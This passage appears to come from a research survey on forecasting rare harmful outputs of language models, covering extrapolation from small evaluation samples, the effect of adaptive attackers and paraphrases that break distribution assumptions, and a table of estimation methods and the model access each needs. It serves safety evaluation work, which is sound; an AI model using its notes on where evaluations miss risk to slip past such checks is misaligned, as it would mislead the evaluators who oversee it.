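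Jones and colleagues forecast the highest risk among 90,000 queries from a sample of 900, and 86% of their forecasts for chemical and biological misuse were within a factor of ten. Across a wider range of evaluation sizes, 72% were within a factor of ten and 34% were too low. Most of these tests measured risk as the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which is quick to compute but excludes other wordings. In a smaller test with sampled responses, forecasts of the highest risk were off by 0.17 on average.

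The method assumes that deployment prompts come from the same distribution as the evaluation prompts. An attacker who adapts to the model violates this assumption. Even ordinary rewording can matter, since Angell and colleagues found that harmless-looking paraphrases changed a request's risk by several orders of magnitude.

They also used their own estimates to forecast the worst risk among unseen prompts, with good results. But they randomly split 25 paraphrases of each of 309 requests between the evaluation and deployment sets, so nearly every "unseen" prompt was a rewording of one already evaluated. Forecasts for new kinds of request could be much less accurate.

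### What access each method needs

| Method | Access to the target | Assumption that replaces the missing successes |
|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling over responses | Weights, to build the proposal as tested, and token probabilities | The proposal covers all the target's likely ways of failing |
| Activation extrapolation (QLD) | Weights or activations | The two parts of the activation are independent |
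| Splitting in activation space | Weights or activations | The fitted distribution describes extreme activations correctly |
| Weighted ensemble | Activations, as tested, and the ability to continue partial responses | Early signs in a response predict whether it will become harmful |
| Model interpolation | Logits at every token, plus a less safe model with the same tokens | The log of the rate stays linear up to the target |
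| Extreme-value extrapolation | Token probabilities, or responses alone with many repeats | The tail keeps its fitted shape, and deployment prompts resemble evaluation prompts |

An outside evaluator who sees only responses can therefore use only the last of these methods, and only if some prompts succeed. Jones and colleagues sampled each prompt 100 times, and raised this to 500 when fewer than ten prompts had produced a success. If nothing succeeds even then, the evaluator has only an upper bound on the rate. The developer has the weights and could run the other methods.
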